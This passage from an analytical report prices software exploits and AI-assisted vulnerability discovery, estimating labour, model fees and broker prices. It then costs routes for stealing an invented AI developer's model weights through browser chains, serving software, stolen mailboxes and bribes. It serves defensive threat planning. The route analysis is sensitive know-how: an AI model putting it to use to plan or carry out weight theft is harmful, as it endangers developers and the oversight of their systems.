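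D'Antoine expects the most popular products to suffer most. Many of the best exploit developers now work for AI companies, where they train models on the products they know best. Customers may also be less willing to buy exploits if they believe they can produce their own with AI. A developer who finds a flaw with another company's AI model can't be sure the flaw will stay private.

More searching would change the yearly costs by shortening how long exploits last. If every flaw is equally easy to find, a fivefold increase in the rate at which others find and disclose flaws cuts a mean life of 6.9 years to 1.4, and a fourteenfold increase cuts it to six months. Increases of this size seem possible, since Chrome 152 fixed about 16 times as many flaws as one release from 2025. But many of the additional flaws may not have been worth exploiting, and new code brings new flaws, so the number of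 fixes can't be converted directly into a lifespan.

AI could also cause more collisions without finding more flaws. Two teams that search the same code with the same model will tend to find the same flaws. This increases m in the fish-counting formula and makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low. A defender who saw duplicates rise sharply could conclude that a product was nearly free of flaws, when the model was missing the same ones every time. A flaw that current models can't find would keep more of its value for an attacker.

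There is good evidence that AI models are now capable enough to find software flaws. Forescout, a security company, reports that 55 percent of the models it tested a year earlier failed basic vulnerability research. In its newer tests, every model succeeded and half could produce working exploits. The models also found a flaw in software that Forescout's researchers had already analysed by hand. These results show that more people can now search for flaws, but they don't measure how often two searchers find the same one.

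Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public fix was available, using little more than a rumour of what it was about. This is a single case, and the hint made the search much easier. The case matters most for flaws that have been reported privately but not yet fixed. Software makers have often kept such flaws secret for weeks while preparing a patch, and an attacker who hears of one may now be able to build an exploit in that time. The attacker would then have a cheap, short-lived exploit without needing a broker.

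D'Antoine's argument is plausible, but d'Antoine gives no measured lifespans, and d'Antoine's firm works in the trade the argument describes. Google could test the argument directly by applying Herr and colleagues' rules to Chrome's reports from 2026 and comparing the result with the earlier 10.8 percent. It would have to allow for faster fixes, because a flaw fixed in a week has less time to be reported twice than one that stays open for two months.

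For heavily searched software such as browsers and phones, a planner could calculate the yearly cost twice, using mean exploit lives of 1.4 years and six months. The six-month figure is an assumption, and it raises the yearly cost of a $1 million exploit from $834,000 to $2.12 million. If an attacker's budget lies between those two amounts, the planner shouldn't rely on the higher one as protection without evidence that exploits for that product stop working that quickly.

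## Estimating what an exploit costs to make

An attacker with its own researchers pays wages and computing bills instead of a market price. A planner can add these up to check a published price or to estimate the cost of an exploit for a product that no broker lists.

### The labour in one exploit

For 159 of the exploits in the RAND data, the records show both when the group found the vulnerability and when the exploit fully worked. Ablon and Bogart found a median of 22 days between the two dates. Developers finished 71 percent of the exploits within a month and almost a third within a week, but one in ten took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. These are calendar days, and a developer who got stuck might put an exploit aside for months, so the longest times probably overstate the time spent working.

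The records don't show how long the group searched before it found each vulnerability, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams and individuals in the trade. One company said its searches took about a month on average and very rarely more than two. Another estimated two to three weeks.

A month of searching and 22 days of development come to about 37 working days. Ablon and Bogart assumed a salary of $150,000 and overheads of 40 percent, so a developer costs $210,000 a year, or about $805 per working day. The labour for one exploit then costs $29,915.

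That figure leaves out searches that found nothing and exploits that never worked. One team in the same study reported that each of its researchers ships about four fully working exploits a year. At $210,000 a year per researcher, that comes to $52,500 per exploit, including the failed work.

Ablon and Bogart concluded that most of the cost of a zero-day comes from its value to buyers and the lack of supply, not from labour. This is clearly right for an exploit that sells for $1 million, but less clear for ordinary exploits, most of which they say sold to governments for $50,000 to $100,000. Labour of $29,915 is 30 to 60 percent of such a price, and labour of $52,500 is 53 to 105 percent. If the labour spent on failed attempts is included, wages may explain most of the price of an ordinary exploit.

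These averages also combine researchers with very different output. One of the 21 researchers in the RAND data was responsible for 41 of about 200 exploits, while ten had three or fewer each. (The group withheld some exploits, so the counts are incomplete.) An attacker that can't hire someone that productive will pay far more than $52,500 per exploit, however many people it employs.

A full chain takes much longer. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) estimates that before AI models, a chain against Chrome took four people six to nine months. At RAND's rate, that labour costs $420,000 to $630,000. Crowdfense's offer of $1.5 million for a desktop Chrome chain is between two and four times as much, and the difference could cover failed projects, the risk of a collision and the seller's profit. The time estimate is one practitioner's judgement. RAND's salary figure is ten years old,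 so the true labour cost may have been higher.

### From a suspicion to an exploitable flaw

AI models can now do much of this work, and their users pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Pesoli and colleagues wrote equations for defenders to estimate the cost of such a search, but the first three steps are the same for an attacker.

The first step is to generate candidates, which are reports of possible flaws. If the model runs k times, the cost is

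G = k(T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + tools

where T_in and T_out are the average numbers of tokens that the model reads and writes per run, and r_in and r_out are the prices per token. Pesoli and colleagues give $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A thousand runs that each read a million tokens and write 200,000 would cost $10,000, plus the computers on which the model tests its ideas.

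Somebody then has to check the candidates. With N candidates, h hours of checking for each and an hourly wage of w, validation costs

V = N × h × w

If a share s of the candidates are real flaws, each real flaw costs (G + V) / (N × s).

Most real flaws are still useless to an attacker, so the third step is to find out which ones lead anywhere. If this costs I in total and a share x of the real flaws prove exploitable, each exploitable flaw has cost

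(G + V + I) / (N × s × x)

Pesoli and colleagues apply part of this to a search of Firefox in which Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. The table uses those two counts, but its model fees, $150 hourly wage, hours per report and count of two exploitable flaws are invented.

| Step | Cost of the step | What is left | Total cost so far, per item left |
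|---|---|---|---|
| Generate candidates | $10,000 | 112 reports | $89 |
| Check each report for two hours | $33,600 | 22 real flaws | $1,982 |
| Study each real flaw for 20 hours | $66,000 | 2 exploitable flaws | $54,800 |

Validation costs more than three times as much as the model. At $150 an hour, it costs more than the model fees if each report takes more than 36 minutes to validate. Using their own assumptions, Pesoli and colleagues estimate $5,600 to $56,000 for validation and assume $5,000 to $20,000 for the model.

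An attacker can spend less than a defender, who has to check all 112 reports, because the attacker can stop at the first exploitable flaw. If two of the reports lead to an exploitable flaw and the attacker checks the reports in random order, the first such flaw will turn up after about 38 reports on average. By then the attacker will have studied about eight real flaws and spent roughly $44,000. The attacker also skips the last two steps in Pesoli and colleagues' full equation, which are preparing a fix and getting it reviewed and released.

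The equations have no term for the work of turning an exploitable flaw into a finished exploit.

### Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview and Opus

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People have since quoted the cost as both $50 and $20,000. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Anthropic ran the model a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and got several dozen findings. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50.

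The $50 cost of the successful run is never the right figure, because an attacker also has to pay for the runs that fail. If any of the "several dozen" findings would do, each cost at most $833 if there were 24 of them, or $417 if there were 48. If the attacker needs one particular kind of flaw and only one run in a thousand finds it, the cost is the full $20,000.

These figures are all model fees for a company that runs its own models. They omit the hours people spent on checking and the cost of the harness (the software that feeds code to the model, runs its tests and sorts the results). A single Firefox release later fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. For that work, Mozilla used a harness built on its existing testing systems, and existing staff for checking and releasing fixes. An attacker without such systems has to build some of them first.

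Anthropic also tried to turn Firefox flaws into exploits. Several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each counting the failed attempts. Anthropic stressed that the exploits worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's security features removed, and that the model wasn't yet writing full chains. The $2,000 is therefore not comparable with the $300,000 that Crowdfense offers for a Firefox chain.

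### A Chrome chain for $40,000

XBOW, which sells AI-driven security testing, came much closer to making an exploit that a broker would buy. Its exploit chain used three previously unknown flaws in Chrome to run code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt built it between 2 and 7 August 2026 with AI agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public. The agents searched Chrome's code, tested ideas and developed parts of the exploit. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which parts to combine.

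Dolan-Gavitt estimates the model fees for the six days at roughly $40,000, based on the company's own calculation from its usage logs. Google's $250,000 reward is independent evidence that the exploit chain worked.

XBOW had done a lot of work before those six days began. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the company set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January and that its first Chrome chain took two months. One version of the August chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws, but XBOW replaced that part with a backup it had ready. The cost of the exploit should therefore include finding the flaws that XBOW didn't use.

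The demonstration video shows the chain opening Calculator from a beta version of Chrome. That proves control of the computer, but it doesn't show that the chain works as reliably or on as many versions as brokers require.

The next table fills these gaps with invented values. The assumptions are that half of the six-day attempts succeed, that two people then need two months to make the chain reliable, and that three people spent the seven months from January to August learning Chrome and building tools. Each person costs $210,000 a year, which is RAND's figure.

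| Cost | If the team builds one chain | Per chain, if it builds five |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees and one researcher for six days, failures included | $89,700 | $89,700 |
| Making the chain reliable | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Learning and tool building | $367,500 | $73,500 |
| Total | $527,200 | $233,200 |

On these assumptions, a newcomer's first chain costs about what Dolan-Gavitt estimated for the years before AI, and much of the saving comes on later chains. A planner should therefore ask whether the attacker has built a chain before. A spyware firm or intelligence service that already has its tools would pay for only the first two items, about $160,000, for its next chain.

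Six days also seems to have been unusually fast for 2026. The security firm Calif built a Chrome exploit chain from five flaws, with help from models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*, this took three months of part-time work, ending in early June with a reliable exploit. Google paid Calif $117,000 in rewards.

### Finding a flaw that the tester knows about

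Xint, another company that sells AI vulnerability discovery, reported the steepest fall in cost. It tested seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine that wasn't in their training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. A model found it for $43 in July, and another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24 in September.

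Because the flaw stayed the same, the test is good evidence that models improved quickly, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay. Xint knew there was a flaw to find and could recognise the right answer, while an attacker has to search code that may contain nothing useful and check every false alarm. Pesoli and colleagues make this objection to all tests that use known flaws, and suggest measuring the cost of searching until the first useful finding.

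Suppose an attacker divides a browser into 1,000 parts and spends $4.24 in model fees on each, or $4,240 in total. If this turns up 200 possible flaws and each takes an hour to check at $150 an hour, checking costs another $30,000. The attacker would then have some real flaws, perhaps including a critical one, but would not yet have an exploit.

Failed attempts also cost money, but each one costs little. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, a page of results from a public test of AI models, lists eight V8 flaws in a row that the model didn't solve, at $6 to $29 each. An attacker can afford hundreds of failures at these prices, so the fees matter less than the time of the person who decides which results are worth pursuing.

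Expert time was a large part of the cost when the security firm Hacktron used Claude Opus to write a Chrome exploit. According to Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, the researcher gave the model flaws that were already public and an outdated version of Chrome, so the bill excludes the cost of finding the flaws. Cyber Security News reports $2,283 in model fees over a week and 20 hours of human guidance. At RAND's rate, those hours add about $2,000, nearly doubling the bill.

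Newer models need less guidance. Three months later, the same researcher, Pedhapati, ran a similar test on them. *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that one model built an exploit for the part of a recent Chrome that displays web pages, with only limited nudges. The exploit doesn't escape the sandbox, so it is only one part of a full chain.

### WordPress for $25

In July 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a previously unknown flaw that let an attacker take over WordPress websites without logging in. The title of Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) compares that price with $25 of AI use. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the researchers adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem, and told the model to use at most four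 agents and work for at least six hours. The model found a database flaw and used it to take full control of the site in just over ten hours.

The $25 doesn't include the researchers' time, any earlier searches that failed, or other people's failures. If a thousand researchers each spend $25 on a new model and one of them finds a spectacular exploit, people will read that it cost $25, although the researchers spent $25,000 in total.

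Cost estimates can also miss the expense of getting access to a suitable model. Techzine notes that GPT-5.6 Sol allows security work fairly broadly, while Anthropic's Fable 5 does not. Attackers whose accounts get blocked may have to run a weaker model on their own computers, which would take more attempts.

### Will prices follow costs down?

Xint argues that the money and skill an ordinary attacker needs are falling every few months. If so, more people can produce exploits, and competition between them should lower prices. Buyers may also pay less for an exploit if they expect someone else to find the flaw soon.

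In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, which also sells AI vulnerability discovery, expects the opposite for the best exploits. Vlcek accepts that shallow flaws and exploits for known flaws have lost most of their value, but argues that buyers, who pay for exclusivity, should pay more for flaws that common tools miss. Everyone who asks the same public model gets much the same answers, so a flaw that one prompt can find won't stay exclusive. As tools improve, the flaws they once missed become easier to find, and those still out of reach replace them at the top of the market.

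The WordPress case gives this some support. Searchlight Cyber withheld the details over a weekend so that site owners could update, and in that time Calif and Hacktron each worked out the full chain. But they had a published fix to study, so their success is better evidence of how quickly an n-day becomes widely available than of how long an unreported flaw would have stayed secret.

Vlcek's price evidence is weaker. It consists of top offers of $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million "today". The early figures match Zerodium's lists and the later ones match Crowdfense's, and they cover different products. Crowdfense was already offering $7 million and $9 million in April 2024, before the AI results of 2026, so the increase can't show how the market responded to them. Crowdfense's April 2026 offers can't either, because XBOW and Searchlight Cyber got their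 results in July and August.

Vlcek also reports that different AI search tools find sets of flaws that barely overlap when run on the same code. This helps a company that sells such a tool, but it doesn't fit easily with scarcity. By the fish-counting method, a small overlap suggests that a great many flaws remain. An attacker whose exploit stops working could then look for a replacement among them, unless very few are exploitable.

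Both sides can be right about different products. A fall in production cost lowers c/q, the lowest price a seller can sustain, but it doesn't change what the exploit is worth to the buyer. Suppose c/q for some product falls from $500,000 to $100,000 while customers still value an exploit at $2 million. If 20 teams can make one, they will undercut each other until the price approaches $100,000. If only two can, they may keep charging $1.5 million and make more profit.

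Production costs could also fall less than model fees suggest, because defenders use the same models. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, but vendors fix so many flaws that attempts succeed only a fifth as often, the expected cost of an exploit falls only by half. XBOW's lost component is a small example of this.

Pesoli and colleagues expect unproven reports to become cheaper and well-documented reports that save the maker work to earn a premium. They expect finished exploit chains to remain a different product with their own price.

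Google's rewards for Chrome partly fit that forecast. In the spring, the company cut its basic reward for a memory-safety flaw but left the reward for a full chain unchanged. In October, it quadrupled the basic rates, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*. Prices therefore clearly rose from late 2026, but from a very low level. Google sets these rewards to attract the kinds of reports it wants, so they are weak evidence of what brokers pay.

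### When to discard an old price

An unclaimed reward supports a floor on cost only for people with the tools that existed while it was on offer. Google introduced its current rules for Chrome rewards in April 2026, and XBOW was the first to earn the full $250,000 under them. In July, a planner might have inferred from the lack of claims that an exploit chain cost more than that. By the end of the first week of August, XBOW had built one for $40,000 in model fees. When a new model does clearly better on similar software, the planner should stop counting earlier months without a claim as evidence for a floor.

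A price that somebody paid stays valid longer as an upper limit on an attacker's cost than as an estimate of it. If a buyer got a Chrome exploit chain for $1 million in 2024 and sellers still offer the same terms, an attacker with the same contacts needn't spend more than that today. But the true cost may have fallen far below $1 million since then, so the old price can no longer serve as an estimate of what the attacker will spend.

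A planner shouldn't use a price to estimate cost if someone has made a comparable product for much less, even after generous allowances for expenses missing from the reported figure. This rules out the $500,000 offer for a WordPress exploit. The $25 exploit would cost $32,500 if only one search in a hundred succeeded and each also took two hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. That is still only about a fifteenth of the offer. Even if making the exploit reliable doubled its cost, a website owner shouldn't assume that an attacker needs anything close to $500,000.

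For desktop Chrome the gap is smaller. At the invented costs above, a chain would cost $233,200 to $527,200 to make, or roughly a sixth to a third of Crowdfense's $1.5 million. A planner could use that range for a team able to build the chain itself, and $1.5 million as roughly what an attacker who has to buy one would pay.

None of these tests attacked an iPhone, so they don't show whether the $7 million offer for a zero-click iOS chain reflects what one costs to make. A planner could instead estimate the cost from labour. If a chain took eight people a year, which is an invented figure, it would cost $1.7 million at RAND's rate before counting failed projects, and $5 million if one project in three succeeded. If AI halved the labour, the $5 million would fall to $2.5 million plus model fees. An estimate for phones depends mostly on team size and success rate, so a planner would learn more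 by asking people who have built such chains about those two numbers than by consulting another price list.

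## Pricing a route into an AI developer's systems

An attacker who uses a Chrome exploit chain to take over an engineer's browser still has to reach the servers that hold the model weights, and some attackers will find a way in that doesn't involve Chrome. A planner therefore has to price whole routes, meaning sequences of steps that take an outsider to the protected asset. They list the software an attacker must get past, find a low and a high cost for each step, add up the costs for each route and choose the cheapest route.

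In this example, an invented developer wants to know what it would cost to steal its weights. Most of the prices come from real offers, rewards and sales, but the layout of the developer's systems, the chances of success and the attacker's team are made up.

### The software in the way

The developer's engineers work on laptops with Chrome and a few other programs. One sign-in service gives them access to many systems, and a code-hosting company stores their source code. Training jobs run in containers on Linux servers, inside virtual machines that a hypervisor keeps apart. Customers' requests go to model-serving software, which loads the weights into graphics processors (GPUs) and returns the model's answers.

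The letters in the table are a coarser version of the evidence ranking for exploit sales. A means somebody paid the price, B means somebody publicly offered it, and C means it comes from expert judgement.

| Software | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a staff laptop | $250,000, Google's bounty (A) | $3 million, a broker's offer in 2024 (B) |
| Sign-in service | Unknown | Unknown |
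| Code hosting | Unknown | Unknown |
| Linux, including containers | $21,000, Google's contest reward (B) | $500,000, an expired Zerodium offer (B) |
| Hypervisor | $250,000, Google's contest prize (B) | $500,000, Crowdfense's offer (B) |
| Model-serving and GPU software | $33,000, from experts' estimates (C) | $1.4 million, from experts' estimates (C) |

One price can cover more than one step. The price of a full Chrome chain already includes the escape from the browser's sandbox, so the planner shouldn't add that step separately. Containers share the host's Linux kernel, so one Linux exploit can cover both the container and the host.

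The $3 million figure is probably for the wrong product. Pesoli and colleagues cite it as Crowdfense's 2024 maximum for Chrome, but on Crowdfense's 2026 list that sum is for attacks on Android phones, and desktop Chrome is listed at $1.5 million. The planner can keep $3 million as a deliberately high figure and check later whether using $1.5 million would change the answer.

Brokers don't list model-serving software, so the table's figures for it come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Experts estimated how likely five kinds of attacker were to succeed with each of 38 methods. They gave a lone professional with $10,000 a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding a useful flaw in the software that AI models run on, and a criminal group with $1 million a 60 to 80 percent chance. Dividing each budget by the midpoint of its range gives about $33,000 and $1.4 million. These are the least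 reliable figures in the table, because the experts had an average technology company in mind and RAND marked this method as one that could change very rapidly.

The planner should keep rows with unknown prices in the table. A sign-in service without a published price may be cheap to break, so any total that leaves it out may be too high.

### Adding up a route

Let Pᵢ be the price of whatever the attacker needs for step i, and sᵢ the chance that it works against this developer. If the attacker has to pay again after each failure, the step costs Pᵢ/sᵢ on average. The cost of a route with n steps is then

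R = P₁/s₁ + P₂/s₂ + … + Pₙ/sₙ + W + O

where W is the wages of the attacker's staff and O is the cost of operations, such as servers and implants. The cost of breaking into the system is the cost of its cheapest route:

C = min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ)

The chance s differs from q, the chance that an attempt to build an exploit succeeds. A broker's price is for a finished exploit, so it already covers the seller's failed attempts. The exploit can still fail in use because the engineer has a different version of the software, never opens the link or notices something odd. If the exploit remains secret and usable after a failure, the attacker pays only for another try, and P/s overstates the attacker's cost.

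The table shows prices for two routes. In one, the attacker takes over an engineer's browser, uses the engineer's permissions to reach a training server, and needs a Linux exploit to get from there to the weights. In the other, the attacker starts as a customer of the model-serving system and must get through the container and the hypervisor. Each exploit works half the time. The figures for model-serving software already allow for failure, so the planner doesn't divide them by the success rate again. The low figure for operations is invented, and the high one, $1 million, is an estimate that Ablon and Bogart collected for an implant.

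| Cost | Browser route, low | Browser route, high | Serving route, low | Serving route, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome chain | $500,000 | $6 million | – | – |
| Model-serving software | – | – | $33,000 | $1.4 million |
| Linux exploit | $42,000 | $1 million | $42,000 | $1 million |
| Hypervisor exploit | – | – | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Operations | $50,000 | $1 million | $50,000 | $1 million |
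| Total before wages | $592,000 | $8 million | $625,000 | $4.4 million |

The browser route is cheaper if all the low figures are right, and the serving route is cheaper if all the high ones are. Breaking into the system therefore costs $592,000 to $4.4 million, before wages. The doubt about the Chrome price doesn't affect this range, because replacing the $3 million for Chrome with $1.5 million only lowers the browser route's high total to $5 million, which is still more than $4.4 million.

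Ablon and Bogart assumed $210,000 a year for each person. At that rate, three people working for three months would add $157,500, and ten people working for six months would add $1.05 million.

These totals assume that the developer keeps its software up to date, which is hard because many desktop programs contain their own copy of a browser. Hacktron's $2,283 exploit attacked the copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord, which was nine major versions behind. Including 20 hours of a researcher's time, the exploit cost about $4,300. Old Linux servers are also cheap to attack. According to lucavauda's blog post *Failure got cheap*, AI produced a working exploit chain for a publicly known Linux flaw in about a day for under $2,000. It succeeded with more than half of 40 such flaws, so an exploit would cost less than $4,000 including the failures. If the developer's engineers ran a program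 as old as that copy of Discord and its servers were missing fixes, the low total for the browser route would fall from $592,000 to about $67,000.

Using the cheapest known route to estimate an attacker's cost introduces two opposing errors. Suppose two routes each really cost $1 million, and the planner's estimates for them are independent and equally likely to be $500,000 or $2 million. The lower estimate will be $500,000 three times out of four, so the minimum tends to be too low. But if the planner has missed a cheaper route, the minimum will tend to be too high. Better prices reduce only the first error, because pricing Chrome exploits more accurately doesn't help the planner find a missing route.

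### Steps that succeed or fail together

The route formula assumes the attacker can repeat a failed step without losing the others. In a real break-in, an alarm at the second step may lead the developer to discover the first, and the attacker then loses both exploits. If the attacker has to buy the whole set again after any failure, the average cost is the set's price divided by the chance that all the steps work in the same attempt.

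At the low figures, the set of exploits for the browser route costs $271,000. If the two steps are independent and each works half the time, both work in one attempt out of four, and the exploits cost an average of $1.08 million per success. That is twice the $542,000 that the route formula gives.

The steps are rarely independent, though. A developer that installs updates slowly on its laptops probably does the same on its servers, and a security team that misses the first break-in may well miss the second. For two steps whose results have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both work is

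s₁s₂ + ρ√(s₁(1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₂))

With a correlation of 0.6 between the steps, the combined chance of success rises from 25 to 40 percent, and the average cost falls from $1.08 million to about $680,000. Assuming the steps are independent therefore makes a carelessly run company look safer than it is.

Correlation between steps also makes the low totals more plausible. Suppose a route has three steps, and each has a one in four chance of being as cheap as its low figure. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three are that cheap is less than 2 percent. If one cause, such as slow updates, makes them all cheap, the chance could be 25 percent.

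An attacker can sometimes use the same exploit at two steps of a route. If the developer runs the same version of Linux on its build servers and its training cluster, an attacker who has to cross both may need to buy only one Linux exploit. The planner should then count the exploit's price only once, but still include the chance of success at each step.

### Exploits the attacker already owns

RAND warns planners that estimates of this kind can overstate a state's costs. In its example, a Chrome exploit costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state with a stock of exploits has already paid for them and can use each one many times, so one more operation costs it much less than that.

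Each use still has a cost, because it may expose the exploit. At a 2 percent chance of exposure per attempt, two attempts cost the owner an average of $120,000 for a $3 million Chrome chain and $20,000 for a $500,000 Linux exploit. If the state also has its own implants and servers and spends only $50,000 on operations, the high total for the browser route falls from $8 million to $190,000. Good monitoring by the developer can matter more to this attacker than the price of Chrome exploits, since raising the chance of exposure to 20 percent per attempt would bring the total to about $1.45 million.

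Governments without their own exploits can rent access from spyware firms such as NSO Group. According to a leaked 2016 price list described in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 per phone. A hundred more phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. A customer that already used the system could add an AI engineer's phone for several thousand dollars, if NSO allowed it. At the time, Zerodium was offering at least $500,000 for an iPhone exploit.

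Subscriptions work similarly. The same compilation lists a 2011 package from the American company Endgame that provided 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million. A subscriber that needs another exploit later in the year may already have paid for a suitable one.

A planner should therefore price each route twice, once for an attacker who has to buy everything and once for an attacker who already owns the exploits. The second attacker's costs are mostly wages, operations and the risk of exposure, and broker lists contain little information about these.

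### Mailboxes and bribes

Every route so far has begun with a software exploit, but many intruders get in another way. Pesoli and colleagues cite two yearly reviews of security incidents from 2025. In Verizon's, exploits were the way in for 20 percent of breaches, stolen or misused credentials for 22 percent and phishing for 16 percent. In Mandiant's, exploits accounted for 33 percent of the cases with a known way in, stolen credentials for 16 percent and email phishing for 14 percent. The two firms see different victims, so it isn't surprising that they disagree about which method is most common. Both reviews show that attackers regularly use credentials where they might have used an exploit, though the shares don't give the cost of each method.

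The best public evidence of what such a substitute costs is the $10,000 to $75,000 per mailbox that i-Soon charged Chinese government agencies. Ellis takes this range from a US indictment, while *Confirmed Historical Prices* attributes it to analyses of documents leaked from the company in 2024. The compilation also lists a $55,000 contract to break into Vietnam's economy ministry. Access to a single mailbox could cost more than access to a whole ministry, presumably because the price depended on the target's defences and what the customer would pay.

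i-Soon charged for each mailbox it got into, so its price already covers failed attempts, and dividing by a success chance would count them twice. But a mailbox isn't the same as an engineer's access to a training server. Many employees have no such access, and a developer can require a physical security key that a thief can't copy from an email. Suppose one mailbox in five leads to an account that reaches the server. The attacker then spends $50,000 to $375,000 on mailboxes in place of the Chrome chain, and still needs the Linux exploit.

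An attacker who bribes an employee might not need any exploits. Bribes have no public price list, but Peter Williams's deals for stolen exploits give a rough idea. His first contract was for about $240,000, and he received $1.3 million in all. An AI engineer might want more because of a high salary, or less because of debts or a grudge. If the employee refuses, the attacker pays nothing, but the employee may report the offer and end the operation.

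| Route | Low total before wages | High total before wages |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | $592,000 | $8 million |
| Model serving | $625,000 | $4.4 million |
| Mailbox | $142,000 | $2.4 million |
| Bribe | $290,000 | $2.3 million |

The cost of breaking into the system falls from $592,000–$4.4 million to $142,000–$2.3 million. Better browser security would no longer raise the cost of stealing this developer's weights, even if it made Chrome exploit chains ten times as expensive.

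Buying mailboxes would stay cheaper than buying a Chrome chain unless far fewer of them led to a useful account. At the low figures ($10,000 for a mailbox and $500,000 for a chain), the share would have to fall below one in 50. The developer can reduce it by giving fewer people access to the weights and by making a password useless on its own.

i-Soon's targets were probably easier to break into than an AI developer's staff, and its wages were probably lower than an American firm's. It sold to state agencies, so a criminal group couldn't place an order. Still, since i-Soon had to cover its costs, its prices suggest that a competent team can break into many mailboxes for less than $75,000 each.

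### RAND's five kinds of attacker

The planner can compare these totals with what attackers can spend. RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity (OC) categories, OC1 to OC5. The last three columns give the experts' estimates of how likely the most capable attacker in each category is to succeed with a given method.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Finding and using a zero-day | Exposed credentials | Bribes |
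|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Up to 20% |
| OC2, lone professionals | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 20–40% | 40–60% | Up to 20% |
| OC3, criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| OC4, ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Over 80% | Over 80% | 60–80% |
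| OC5, their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

In these estimates, an attack succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them, so the 60 to 80 percent figure for criminals is not their chance of getting a model. The experts also assumed that the company had only basic protection.

The budgets probably leave out wages. At $210,000 a year each, the 100 people in an OC4 operation would cost $21 million, more than twice the category's budget. RAND's definitions leave this unclear, and staff cost less in some countries. It is safest to compare the cost of the attacker's purchases with the budget, and the number of people needed with the size of the team.

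In this example, OC1 and OC2 can't afford even the lowest total of $142,000, while OC4 and OC5 can afford the highest. The result for OC3, a criminal group, depends on where in the range the true cost lies. A reasonable middle value for a range this wide is the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the low and high figures), because it is off by the same factor whether the true cost is at the low end or the high end. With only the browser and serving routes, the geometric mean is about $1.6 million, which exceeds OC3's budget of $1 million. Adding mailboxes and bribes, which don't require an opening exploit, lowers it to about $570,000, which OC3 can afford.

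OC3 also includes insiders. RAND grouped them with criminal organizations because defending against either takes a similar investment, although insiders have much less money and expertise. An engineer who already has access to the weights might steal them for almost nothing, so the comparison with a budget is meaningless for that person.

Money isn't much of an obstacle for the leading cyber powers. RAND estimates that each can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Raising the cost of a route from $2 million to $5 million would leave it within each operation's budget, though it might lead an agency to pick another target.

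RAND updated this work in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the theft of research ideas instead of weights. It keeps the five categories and their budgets but expands the list of methods to 44. The study's experts thought even amateurs could feasibly exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees and weaknesses in the software supply chain, or trick staff into giving them access. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation.

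The estimate depends heavily on what the attacker wants to steal. Model weights are huge files on a few servers, so an attacker who has broken into a mailbox still has most of the route ahead. A research idea may be in the mailbox, in which case the route ends at the first step and i-Soon's $10,000 to $75,000 could be nearly the whole cost.

The drawback of fixed budgets is that a given sum now buys more than it did. The experts for the 2026 study met in May 2025, almost a year before Hacktron spent $2,283 on AI to build its exploit for an outdated copy of Chrome. A lone professional with $10,000 is more dangerous today than the one RAND's experts rated in 2024, so a planner should treat the old success estimates for the lower categories as too low.

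### Three days from a help forum to OpenAI's code

A real break-in gives a partial test of the method. On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through them, into the company's internal code repositories. The researchers, rootxharsh and colleagues, report that this took less than 72 hours from the first discovery. They used two flaws, one in a component of the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, which the company Discourse hosts, and one in how OpenAI had set up its sign-in service.

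The researchers proved their access by submitting a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's code, and then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers' first report. Discourse had a fix ready two days later and added another layer of protection. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 on 1 September.

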